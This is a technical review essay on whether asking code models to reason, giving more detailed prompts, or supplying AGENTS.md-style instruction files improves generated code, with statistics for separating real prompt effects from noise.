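Zhu and colleagues give an example of a plan that spoils a program. The task is to find the smallest number of products that cost exactly n dollars in total, given a list of prices. When the model wrote code directly, it used dynamic programming, which finds the best answer for smaller amounts and builds up from them. When it reasoned first, in the fourth step of its plan it chose a greedy algorithm, which keeps subtracting prices from the total and counting the products. The sixth step was to declare the task impossible if the remaining amount became negative.

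Suppose the products cost $3 and $4 and the total must be $6. A greedy program that starts with the most expensive product takes the $4 one and has $2 left. Both products cost more than that, so the program reports that there is no solution. Dynamic programming finds the solution, which is to take the $3 product twice.

The model already had the right method available, but once it had written that it would use a simpler one, the wrong program became the natural continuation of its text. One example can't show how often this happens, but it fits Jin and colleagues' finding that a poor plan from another model can lead to a worse program than no plan.

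Reasoning may also make a solution needlessly complicated. *IndustryCode* (2026), a benchmark of industrial programming tasks, compares models with their thinking mode on and off. Thinking improved some models' accuracy, by an average of 4.7% on parts of problems and 7.65% on whole problems, but made other models less accurate. The researchers attribute the declines to over-engineered code with more syntax errors, and to models mixing their reasoning into the final program. Stray reasoning text could stop a program from running even if its algorithm is correct.

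### When the reasoning is right and the code is wrong

Correct reasoning doesn't guarantee correct code. *Are They All Good?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three reasoning models, OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Each model tried to write 230 Python functions from open-source projects and add 111 new features to existing software. Of the 1,023 resulting programs, only 210 passed their tests. Human annotators then judged whether the reasoning behind each program was correct.

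The paper reports that 18.5% of the programs written after correct reasoning were wrong, mainly because the models didn't follow their own steps. It also reports that 11.9% of the correct programs came with faulty reasoning, so a model can sometimes recover from a mistake in its plan.

The second figure matches the paper's detailed results (25 of 210), but the first doesn't. Those results show 241 cases of correct reasoning, of which 56 led to a failed program, or 23%. The two kinds of task also differ enormously:

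| Task | Correct reasoning | Program still failed |
|---|---|---|
| Single functions | 182 | 12 (7%) |
| New features | 59 | 44 (75%) |

Correct reasoning nearly always led to working code for a single function but usually didn't for a new feature, perhaps because the feature's code has to fit into a large project that the reasoning covers only in outline.

The link between reasoning and code may be weaker than these figures suggest, because the annotators could see the test results as they judged the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1's single functions, they rated the reasoning correct in all 70 cases where the program passed and faulty in all 160 where it failed. This perfect match suggests that knowing the results influenced their ratings.

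Zhang and colleagues traced 53.6% of the problems in the models' reasoning to missing context or unclear instructions, and 40.1% to the models. In one task, the model had to write a function that removes the separator at the end of a file path, but the instructions didn't specify what to do with two separators in a row. The model's code removed both, although passing the tests required removing only one. In about 60% of the faults the researchers attributed to the models, the model missed a requirement that the prompt left unstated, such as handling boundary cases. In another 36%, it misread what the prompt did state. Redundant or badly ordered steps were rare.

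The study shows that after a model starts to reason, it can make a mistake in the plan or in turning the plan into code. But these models reasoned every time, so the study can't show that any program would have worked without the reasoning.

A model's ability also affects how well it carries out a plan. Jin and colleagues gave the same structured plans to a smaller and a larger model of the same family. Of the problems that only one of them solved, the larger model solved about 67%. The smaller models more often mishandled data types and boundary cases or wrote code that didn't match the plan. Larger models write better code anyway, so the comparison doesn't measure the harm from planning, but it may help explain why the loss in Qwen's chat models disappeared at larger sizes.

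### Losing sight of the request

Reasoning also puts text between the request and the code. In the instruction-following experiments, models' attention to constraints was lower after they had reasoned. *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation* (Tian and Zhang, 2025) found a similar decline while models were writing the code itself. In five code models, the share of the last layer's attention that went to the prompt fell as the answers grew longer.

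As with attention to constraints, some of this fall is inevitable. If a model spread its attention evenly, a prompt of 100 tokens would receive all of it at the start and 20% of it after 400 tokens of output.

Failed programs were also longer than successful ones. On LiveCodeBench, they were about 40% longer for easy and medium problems and nearly twice as long for hard ones. Tian and Zhang interpret this as evidence that long outputs cause errors. The difference could equally arise because models write more code when they can't find a solution, or because the problems within each level still differ in difficulty.

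Their intervention is better evidence. At every token, they ran the model once with the full prompt and once with the task description masked. The logits, which are the scores the model gives to each possible next token, were then combined as follows:

new score = ω × (score with the description) + (1 − ω) × (score without it)

Setting ω to 1 changes nothing, and higher values give the description more influence. For example, if a token scores 4 with the description and 3 without it, setting ω to 1.25 raises its score to 4.25. The best values averaged 1.28.

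The largest gain was 12.9 points, when DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B rose from 75.6% to 88.5% on HumanEval. In that experiment, the researchers applied the method only after a first program had failed the tests, which gave the model a second attempt and protected every program that was already correct. When they applied it to all problems, the same model reached 83.2%, and the average gain across six models was 4.7 points. These results are a fairer estimate of the method's benefit, and they still suggest that models underuse the task description.

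The results on other tasks fit the explanation only partly. Llama 3.1 8B gained 9.8 points on HumanEval and nothing on MMLU, where the answer is a single option and there is little output to draw attention from the prompt. But it gained only 1.1 points on GSM8K, where it has to write out several steps. Tian and Zhang did not test a request to reason, and their models date from 2024 or earlier. Lost attention is therefore a plausible reason why such a request could harm code, but it has not been directly tested.

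### Does more thinking produce worse code?

Huang and colleagues tested four reasoning models to see whether long reasoning itself spoils programs. If it did, models that reasoned longer should do worse, and cutting their reasoning short should help. On HumanEval Pro, all four models solved between 76.0% and 77.1% of the problems, although Qwen3-32B used a median of 3,318 thinking tokens and the other three used about 2,400 to 2,500.

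On MBPP Pro, Qwen3-32B again produced the longest reasoning, with a median of 2,221 tokens, and had the highest score, 69.5%. Two of the other models scored 67.5% and 65.7%, below the 68.1% Qwen3-32B scored with reasoning off. In bug fixing, the four models solved only 6.0% to 7.9% of the tasks. Longer reasoning was therefore not consistently associated with better or worse code, but these comparisons are between models that differ in more than reasoning length.

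Huang and colleagues ran a cleaner test in which Qwen3-32B wrote programs from stored reasoning. The table shows how the model did on HumanEval Pro with all of that reasoning and with only the beginning.

| Source of the reasoning | All of it | First three-quarters | First half | First quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76.8% | 76.2% | 74.2% | 72.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.3% | 77.4% | 76.2% | 72.4% |
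| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.7% | 79.1% | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 77.4% | 78.0% | 75.8% | 74.0% |

Reasoning from all four models gave lower scores when only a quarter of it remained, by 4.4 points on average. None of the study's losses was statistically significant after a correction for its many comparisons, but a test with 164 problems can easily miss a loss of that size. The later reasoning seems to have been mostly unnecessary and occasionally useful. If it had been spoiling many programs, removing it should have raised the scores.

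The content of a model's reasoning depends on the task. In code generation, annotators classed 43% of the reasoning segments as choosing an approach and 34% as checking it. In bug fixing, they classed 46% as finding the fault and only 5% as checking. Long reasoning about a bug may therefore contain very little that would catch a bad repair.

### Remedies for particular causes

For bad plans on easy problems, Zhu and colleagues propose a method called UnCert-CoT, which has the model reason only where it is uncertain. Before each new line of code, the method looks at the model's probabilities for the next token. One of its two measures of uncertainty is

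U = 1 − (p₁ − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. If these are 0.90 and 0.05, U is 0.15 and the model just writes the line. If they are 0.45 and 0.40, U is 0.95. When U is above a chosen threshold, the model writes several short pieces of reasoning, each followed by a version of the line, and the method keeps the version in which the model is most confident.

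On HumanEval, this raised DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's score from 48.1% to 56.1% and CodeLlama-13B's from 42.6% to 47.6%. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved only one more problem. The headline gain of 6.1% on the harder MHPP problems is a relative increase, from 24.7% to 26.2%, or three more problems out of 210.

Part of the benefit comes from choosing among several versions of a line. With only one piece of reasoning at each uncertain point, DeepSeek-Coder scored 52.4%. Still, when the threshold was below 0.1, the model reasoned before many lines it was already fairly sure of, and its accuracy fell below that of the plain model. This supports the idea that unnecessary reasoning can do harm, at least in these older base models.

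Models are poor at stopping bad plans by checking them before writing code. When Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to find faulty reasoning about single functions, it caught less than 9% of cases. A debate among three models caught up to 44%. At most 13% of warnings were reported as correct, which is puzzling because nearly three-quarters of the reasoning was faulty, so random warnings would have been right more often. The measure may have required the model to identify the exact fault. Models were better at repairing faulty reasoning when they received a detailed description of what was wrong.

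Where the harm depends on the wording, a developer can choose the prompt style to suit the problem. Ghoshal and colleagues trained a small network to make this choice from a model's early activations. Its 12 options include the plain prompt, the step-by-step comment and `# As an expert Python programmer`. On the held-out half of HumanEval, the small Qwen chat model scored 53.7% when the network chose the style, 47.6% with the plain prompt and 34.1% with the step-by-step comment.

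However, always using the expert comment gave 56.1%. The router didn't beat the best single style in any of eight settings, and in one it was significantly worse (44.0% against 50.0%). It adds only 84 milliseconds to a generation that takes about 2.6 seconds, but someone first has to run all 12 styles on a set of training problems. Those results would already show which style works best overall, and for these models, using that style for every problem seems to be enough.

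A larger output limit addresses truncation. In the experiment with the 512-token limit, it would have required few extra resources and might have recovered about 5 of the 15 lost points. For reasoning models, a larger limit may not be enough. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) tested seven open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and allowed 32,000 tokens per answer. On harder problems, several models used all 32,000 tokens without starting on the answer in more than half of their attempts.

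Of the answers that overflowed in this way, 94% contained a loop, which the researchers defined as at least three repetitions covering 2,000 characters or more. A model stuck in a loop would probably exceed a larger limit too. The setup may have made loops more common, because the models always chose the most likely next token, which tends to encourage repetition. When Huang and colleagues used some randomness and easier coding problems, a rule that stopped the reasoning once it became repetitive removed only 2% to 6% of it.

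Twist and colleagues had more success with a separate limit on reasoning, after which the model must start its answer. This could raise accuracy and save tokens in models that often ran out of tokens. Asking for shorter reasoning in the prompt worked for some models but not others. Turning reasoning off sometimes did as well as leaving it on, because the model then at least wrote a program, but the larger models still did better with reasoning turned on when the problems were hard algorithmic ones.

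## Do more detailed coding prompts and instruction files produce better code?

Extra detail in a coding prompt helps when it gives the model information about the task that it can't find elsewhere. General instruction files for coding agents have made little measurable difference to whether the code works, although agents often follow them. In the first studies of the question, models did better on problems with short descriptions, which seemed to show that detail was harmful.

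### Short prompts and easy problems

*Is ChatGPT the Ultimate Programming Assistant* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and Codex on 120 programming problems published on the website LeetCode in 2022, after ChatGPT's training data ended. Each prompt contained LeetCode's description of the problem, with its examples and constraints. The problems the models solved had shorter prompts than the ones they failed. *Can OpenSource beat ChatGPT?* (Mayer, Heumann and Aßenmacher, 2024) found the same pattern for ChatGPT and BingChat on 89 LeetCode problems, at all three of the site's difficulty levels.

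Neither team tested whether shortening a prompt made a failed problem solvable. Problems with many rules and special cases need long descriptions and are also harder to program. Comparing problems within a difficulty level only partly controls for this, because a level such as "medium" covers a wide range. Some comparisons also rest on few successes. ChatGPT solved only 10 of the 40 medium problems from 2022, even with five attempts at each.

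In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate length from complexity. They collected 3,120 programs that five models, including GPT-4, had written for 624 Python and Java tasks. Annotators looked for hallucinations, which the paper defines as places where the code obviously conflicts with the request, the surrounding code or established knowledge. They also rated each prompt's complexity from 1 to 3, using criteria such as whether it took several readings to understand or several steps of reasoning to solve.

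Hallucinations became less common as prompts grew to about 350 tokens and more common after that. But among prompts with the same complexity rating, length made no clear difference. A statistical test suggested that complexity accounts for most of the link between length and hallucinations.

The test doesn't show whether long text makes a request complex or a complex task needs a long text. The ratings may also be biased, because the annotators could see whether each program had passed its tests. Of the 1,962 failed programs, 899 contained no hallucination, so the finding may not apply to nearly half of the failures. Still, the finding shows that the LeetCode pattern is weak evidence against long prompts.

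### Removing and confusing the details

Changing a problem's description while keeping its tests gives better evidence. Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, had GPT-4 rewrite the HumanEval and MBPP problems in three ways. One version left out an essential detail, another used ambiguous wording, and the third added a contradiction. Five researchers checked the rewritten descriptions and corrected those that were unrealistic or lacked the intended fault. The table gives the average pass@1 of seven models, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

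| Description | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.7% | 42.1% |
| Incomplete | 45.5% | 24.3% |
| Ambiguous | 40.4% | 25.6% |
| Contradictory | 6.6% | 17.0% |

The paper says that contradictions lowered accuracy by up to 40%, but its results include much larger drops, such as Qwen2.5-32B's fall from 86.0% to 8.5% on HumanEval.

Some of these failures are due more to the changed descriptions than to the model. One MBPP problem asks for the volume of a triangular prism. When the description no longer included the word "triangular", a model wrote a function that takes the area of the base as an input, which is a sensible answer to the new request but fails the original tests. Similarly, when two requirements contradict each other, a program fails if it follows the wrong one. The experiment therefore shows more about how much a program depends on the missing information than about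 how well models handle imperfect wording.

The user may get no warning that a task description is contradictory or unclear. With contradictory HumanEval descriptions, 95% of GPT-4's programs ran without an error, but only 6.7% passed the tests. The models were also poor at recognising unclear descriptions when asked directly.

### Can leaving something out improve the code?

*When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) argues that omitting a detail from one part of a prompt does less harm if another part repeats it. A HumanEval problem has only a short description, so an important detail may appear just once. A LiveCodeBench problem also has constraints, an input format and worked examples, which often repeat details from the description.

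The study used three altered versions of nearly every problem in HumanEval and of 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench. Ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote one program for each version. The table shows the average change in pass@1, in percentage points.

| Change to the prompt | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer words and names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
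| Typing and formatting errors added | −1.5 | −0.4 |

One LiveCodeBench problem shows how the repetition helps. The task is to find the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. Without the words "distinct positive", there is no smallest sum, because negative numbers could make it arbitrarily low. But the prompt still includes an example in which n is 5, k is 4 and the answer is 18 (1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6), from which a model can infer the missing words.

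The small average loss on LiveCodeBench combines many changes in both directions. Across the ten models, removing a requirement repaired 294 programs and broke 387. GPT-5-mini, which had the highest score with the original prompts, fell from 52.5% to 48.5%, so detailed prompts did not fully prevent losses even for that model.

Akli and colleagues attribute the repairs to removing misleading cues. In one problem, the model must find the shortest route that visits every city in a road network. The correct method doubles the total length of the roads and subtracts the longest path through the network. The original prompt gave a maximum road length of 10⁹ units, and the model subtracted the longest single road instead. When the prompt omitted that line, the model used the correct method. In another problem, the model processed a chain of exchanges in the wrong order when the goods were called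 "currency" and in the right order when they were called a "resource".

These explanations are plausible for individual programs, but the repairs could be mostly due to chance. The paper's totals imply that typing and formatting errors repaired about 296 programs and broke 338. These errors removed no requirement, yet they repaired as many programs as removing one did.

Akli and colleagues also point to 47 cases in which at least two models improved on the same problem and none got worse. But they picked out these cases after seeing the results, and random changes would produce many like them. With vaguer wording, 69 problems improved for two or more models, compared with about 58 expected if each model's improvements had fallen on random problems. With a requirement removed, 27 did, compared with about 31 expected. The researchers call their study exploratory and acknowledge that small changes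 may be noise. It gives developers a reason to test a constraint they suspect is causing errors, but not to delete details in the hope of better code.

### Which details are worth adding?

Function names matter as well as requirements. On HumanEval, rewording the description while keeping the function's name lowered the ten models' scores by an average of 3.9 points, and replacing the name with a vaguer one lowered them by another 3.2. The name's benefit may come partly from memorization, since HumanEval's solutions have been public for years and a familiar name could help a model recall one. A clear name might help less with a new problem.

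Information about the surrounding project can prevent some kinds of mistakes. In a sample of 144 tasks, Liu and colleagues found seven programs that misused a library or the project's own code because the prompt lacked necessary information. When they added relevant code from the project, only two programs still had that kind of mistake. They also clarified four ambiguous HumanEval prompts that had led to hallucinations, and three of the four new programs had no hallucinations. These numbers are small, and there was no control to show how many mistakes an unrelated change to the prompt would have removed.

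Extra description is less useful if it doesn't address what makes the task difficult. Tian and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repair 1,783 faulty student programs, with and without a description of the problem each program was meant to solve. The description did not reliably improve the repairs. Tian and colleagues suspect that it drew the model's attention away from the bug, and they recommend giving details such as a failing test case.

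The clearest gain came from rewriting whole task descriptions. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real tasks from open-source projects, most of them bug reports. A model rewrote the descriptions in a standard form, with steps to reproduce the problem, the expected behaviour and, where needed, an exact specification. With the new descriptions, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8% and Qwen3-30B-Coder's from 30.3% to 46.9%.

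The model that rewrote the reports had access to the correct solution, so it may have included hints, although it was instructed not to. The researchers inspected another set of descriptions produced in the same way and found no leaked solutions. Even if hints account for part of the gain, the total gain is far larger than any average gain they found from general instruction files.

### Instruction files for coding agents

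A coding agent reads its context file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, before it starts work. The file typically describes the project, its tools and its coding conventions, and it stays the same for every task. Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether these files help agents complete tasks. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) asked the same question with newer models. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) measured how often an agent follows a rule in the file.

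| Study | Size | What it scored | Effect it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | 438 tasks, four agents | Whether the code passed its tests | About 6 points, averaged over the agents |
| Khatri | 17 tasks, two agents, 288 runs | Whether the code passed its tests | More than 30 points |
| McMillan | 1,650 sessions, 16,050 functions | Whether each function had a required comment | About 10 to 15 points |

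The first figure in the last column is an estimate for the 138 tasks that came with developers' own files. The paper's p-values imply a standard error of about 2 points for the average difference on those tasks, so the study had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point effect. For a single agent, the effect would have to be about twice as large to have the same chance of being detected.

Gloaguen and colleagues collected these 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects. The developers' files averaged 641 words. Each agent attempted every task once without a file, once with a file it had generated and once with the developers' file. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

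| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points and the generated files lowered it by 1.8, but neither change was statistically significant. The true effect of the developers' files could range from a small loss to a gain of about 6 points. The success rate was 4.2 points higher with the developers' files than with the generated ones (p = 0.038), which the paper reports as a relative difference of 7%. This difference would not be significant after correcting for the four comparisons the researchers made. On SWE-bench Lite, whose projects had no files of their own, generated files lowered the success rate by only half a point.

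The evidence that instruction files increase cost is much stronger. Generated files raised the cost by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and the developers' files raised it by about 18%. With a file, agents searched more, ran more tests and took more steps, but they did not find the relevant code noticeably sooner, even though most of the files contained an overview of the project.

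One likely reason is that the files repeated what the agent could read elsewhere. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the projects' other documentation, generated files raised success by about 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' files. A context file may therefore be more useful in a project with little documentation. Similarly, on LiveCodeBench, removing a detail from the prompt did little harm if the rest of the prompt supplied the same information.

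Khatri tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on tasks from three Python projects. The agents worked without a context file, with the whole file in the prompt, or with a set of reference pages they could open when needed. Claude Code's success rate was 53.3% without a file and 55.6% in each of the other two conditions. Codex's success rate was 58.8% without a file, 56.9% with the whole file and 52.9% with the reference pages. None of the differences was statistically significant.

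The experiment was too small to settle the question. Khatri calculates that it would miss a true effect of 30 points 43% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point effect would require about 120 to 200 tasks. A separate analysis puts the effect below 10 to 15 points, but that limit deserves little weight because it rests on so few tasks. Most tasks were also too easy or too hard for a given agent, so it always passed or always failed them regardless of what it had read.

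Khatri examined only four near misses in detail, so they may not be typical. In one, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a login failed. In another, it built the requested optimisation but introduced a bug. A general guide to the project would probably not have prevented either mistake.

### Does obeying the file make the code better?

McMillan measured only whether coding agents followed an instruction file, which doesn't show whether their code worked. The file told Claude Code to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`, which has no effect on how the program runs. Without the instruction, agents never added the comment in 1,669 functions. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to about 60% to 68% of functions in the main conditions.

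The structure of the instruction file had no detectable effect on compliance in McMillan's tests. Compliance was 60.0% with a 25-line file and 64.0% with a 500-line file. In a 250-line file, it was 67.7% when the rule came at the top and 61.8% when it came at the bottom. Splitting the instructions over several files had no clear effect either. With 50 sessions per condition, the study had at least a 98% chance of detecting a 15-point change in compliance due to any of these features, but only a 70% chance of detecting a 10-point change due to file size.

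Even contradicting the instruction made almost no difference to how often Claude followed it. When a second file banned comments inside functions, Claude still added the comment required by the first file to 64.1% of functions, compared with 63.7% without the ban.

The task mattered much more than the file. Claude added the comment to 71.3% of functions when it built a new analytics page, but to only 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall during a session, and the odds of it dropped by an average of 5.6% with each further function. At that rate, an agent that starts at 67% compliance would be at about 53% ten functions later. The decline was much steeper for the analytics page, while a login task showed no decline on average. McMillan noticed this pattern only after collecting the data, so it needs a separate test.

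In the study by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents followed instructions about tools and ran more tests when they had an instruction file, but they didn't complete significantly more tasks. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Some of that gap would exist anyway, since files are more likely to mention uv in projects that use it.

Following an instruction can save time even if it doesn't change the result. One project in Khatri's study had an instruction file that warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. The comparison covers only five tasks, and the differences could be due to chance. It suggests that a specific warning may lower costs, whereas general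 instructions to test and explore tend to raise them.

Rules may also make code worse, although the evidence is mixed. Style rules barely changed the share of working programs in StyleMBPP, but when Qi and colleagues added rules to prompts, models failed some coding problems they had previously solved.

Gloaguen and colleagues came closest to testing this in a real project. They removed one kind of instruction at a time from the generated files and reran GPT-5.2. Without the section on testing, the model's success rate went from 68.1% to 66.7% on the new tasks and from 54.4% to 57.7% on SWE-bench Lite. Neither change was statistically significant, but the average cost fell by 21% and 16%, respectively. Removing the project overview or the instructions about tools also didn't significantly change the success rate.

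## How can a real effect of the prompt be told apart from noise and faulty tests?

GPT-5.2's success rate changed slightly after Gloaguen and colleagues removed the testing advice from its instruction file. Those changes could have come from the prompt, from chance or from a fault in the test. Asking a model to reason usually changes its coding results by no more than this, so a researcher has to rule out chance and faulty scoring before attributing a change to the prompt.

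### How far can chance move a score?

Suppose a model solves about 65% of HumanEval's 164 problems. Those problems are a sample of the many that the test's makers could have written, and another 164 of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. The standard error estimates how far a score typically lies from the one that an endless supply of such problems would give:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.65 × 0.35 / 164) = 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points

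The true rate probably lies within two standard errors of the score, between about 58% and 72%. A two-point improvement, or only three more problems solved, is therefore very weak evidence that a prompt helped. If a researcher tried two prompts on two separate sets of 164 problems, the standard error of the difference would be larger (3.7 × √2 = 5.3 points), and chance could easily produce a gap of up to 10 points. The researcher would need to test each prompt on about 4,550 problems for a two-point gap to be twice its standard error.

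Scores also vary between runs because the model usually chooses its words partly at random. If it has an even chance of solving each of 40 of the 164 problems, and its results on the rest never change, its score varies with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.25) = 3.2 problems, or 1.9 percentage points. Two runs of the same prompt would give different results on about 20 problems. Averaging ten runs cuts this noise to 0.6 points, but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from testing on only 164 problems.

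A good first step is to run the same prompt several times and see how much the score varies. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this randomness, but it also locks each borderline problem into a single result that a trivial edit to the prompt might reverse.

### Comparing the same problems

Researchers can detect smaller effects by giving both prompts the same problems and comparing the results one by one. A very easy problem succeeds with either prompt and a very hard one fails with either, so neither says which prompt is better. McNemar's test uses only the problems whose result changed. If b problems succeed only with the plain prompt and c succeed only with the other prompt, the test calculates

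χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the prompts were equally good, each change would be equally likely to favor either one, independently of the others, and χ² would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The counts in this table are illustrative.

| | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with both prompts | 98 | 103 |
| Solved only with the plain prompt | 9 | 4 |
| Solved only with the request to reason | 12 | 16 |
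| Solved with neither | 45 | 41 |
| Score, plain → request | 65.2% → 67.1% | 65.2% → 72.6% |
| χ² | 3² / 21 = 0.43 | 12² / 20 = 7.2 |

If two prompts were equally good, a split at least as uneven as the 9 to 12 in experiment A would occur about two-thirds of the time, but one at least as uneven as the 4 to 16 in experiment B would occur only about 1% of the time. Both figures are coin-toss probabilities calculated directly, which is safer than relying on χ² with so few changes. If experiment B had used separate problems for each prompt, its gain of 7.3 points would have had a standard error of 5.1 points and been weak evidence of a real effect. Pairing the results reduces the standard error to 2.7 points.

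When Senthil Kumar turned on reasoning in Qwen3-1.7B, about 45 of the 541 answers changed from fail to pass and about 64 from pass to fail. This was the largest loss among the Qwen3 models, and the same calculation gives a χ² of 3.3, just short of the usual threshold for significance. All five models scored lower with reasoning on, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they answered the same prompts, so they don't count as five independent experiments.

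Related questions cause a similar problem within a single experiment. Five wordings of each HumanEval problem produce 820 answers, but a problem that is hard in one wording is usually hard in the others. If results for the same problem have a correlation of 0.8, the 820 answers estimate the average score only as precisely as about 195 independent answers would (820 / (1 + 4 × 0.8)). Treating all 820 as independent gives a standard error of 1.7 points when it should be 3.4.

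The remedy is to treat each family of related prompts as one unit. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of what models choose to protect first, did this when comparing 262 prompts with their paraphrases. It found no reliable shift in four models' choices and limits that conclusion to the rewordings it tested.

Testing many prompts also makes a false positive more likely. If a developer tests 20 useless additions to a prompt at the 5% significance level, and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. The best-performing prompt therefore needs a second test on new problems.

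### Measures of sensitivity

Even a careful comparison of two prompts covers only two wordings. In Ghoshal and colleagues' experiments, one comment asking for step-by-step thinking worsened a small model's results, while another asking it to plan did not. Researchers who want to know how much wording matters therefore word each task in several ways. These invented results show why they need more than one summary measure.

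| Task | Original | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 2 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 3 | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| 4 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 5 | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Score | 80% | 80% | 100% | 60% |

- The average change is the mean score of the new wordings minus the original score: (80 + 100 + 60) / 3 − 80 = 0 points.
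- The spread is the standard deviation of the four scores. Their mean is 80, so it is √((0² + 0² + 20² + 20²) / 4) = 14 points.
- The worst case over the new wordings counts a task only if the model solves it in all three: 3 of 5, or 60%.
- The share solved under every version also requires the original: 2 of 5, or 40%.

So the average suggests that wording makes no difference, yet the model is dependable on only two tasks.

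*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the worst-case measure for code. It applied more than 30 kinds of small edit to HumanEval and MBPP prompts, such as adding typos to the description or changing the style of a function name. Changing `remove_lowercase` to `removeLowercase` made one model of the time convert a text to lower case instead of removing its lower-case letters.

For each kind of edit, they create s random versions of a problem and have the model write n programs for each version. An attempt consists of one program per version and counts as correct only if all s programs pass. Robust pass@k uses the ordinary pass@k formula but replaces c, the number of correct programs, with rc, the number of correct attempts. For k = 1, it is the average of rc / n over all problems.

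The robust drop is the relative fall from pass@k to robust pass@k, which in the invented results is (80 − 60) / 80 = 25%. A third measure counts changes in both directions, and here it is 3 out of 5 because tasks 3 and 4 get worse and task 5 improves.

The worst-case score across versions of a prompt falls as the number of versions grows, even if wording has no effect, just as the rate of following every instruction falls when a prompt has more instructions. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of versions. A fair baseline is the worst-case score from running the original prompt that many times.

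Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs*, measured how steady a model stays when programmers express themselves differently. Their method, PromptSE, rewrites HumanEval problems as developers with different moods and personalities might put them, including frustrated, excited and tired developers. The changes come in three strengths, from small changes of vocabulary to a thorough rewrite. Each problem gets 30 variants at each strength, which makes 14,760 variants across all the problems, and the model writes 16 programs for each variant.

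Instead of counting passes equally, PromptSE weights each program by the probability the model gave it:

score = sum of π_j over all programs j that pass

where the π_j for one prompt add up to 1. If four programs have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and the first and third pass, the score is 0.6, although only half of them work. The method compares the scores before and after rewriting at each strength and combines the results into a stability figure from 0 to 1, called AUC-E. For models whose probabilities are hidden, a lighter version uses plain pass rates. Its results correlate with the full version at about 0.72.

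The small Qwen-1.5B had a stability score (AUC-E) of 0.646, better than those of larger models. A model that fails every time is perfectly stable, so AUC-E means little without the pass rate. Ma and colleagues conclude that performance and stability are largely separate, but the correlation between the two across their 14 models was −0.43 (p = 0.12), which is too uncertain to show whether they are linked.

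### Passing every version

IFEval scores are now so high that they hardly separate the best models. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, asked whether a model that passes an IFEval prompt also passes its close relatives. They gave each of the 541 prompts nine of these, three of each kind. One original asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well, and its relatives include:

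- the same request in different words
- the same request plus a rule about blank lines between paragraphs, which the checker ignores
- a request for around 450 words instead of at least 400

If a prompt had no number or similar detail to adjust, the researchers changed the task and kept the rule. One language model wrote the variants, and a second, which had the scoring program's code in its prompt, screened them. In a trial, the screening model caught 898 of 900 deliberately faulty cases.

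The measure, reliable@10, is 1 for a group if the model passes the original and all nine relatives, and 0 otherwise. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, gives the expected result if a model failed each of the ten independently at its usual rate.

| Model | Original prompts | All ten versions | Relative drop | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18.3% | 66% |
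| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 22.9% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3% | 61.6% | 27.0% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 54.7% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 61.8% | 0.4% |

The often-quoted drop of 61.8% is relative. In percentage points, Qwen3-0.6B's score fell by 36 and GPT-5's by 17.5. Every model scored much higher than it would have if its failures were independent, so the failures were concentrated in certain groups of prompts, as they were in AGENTIF.

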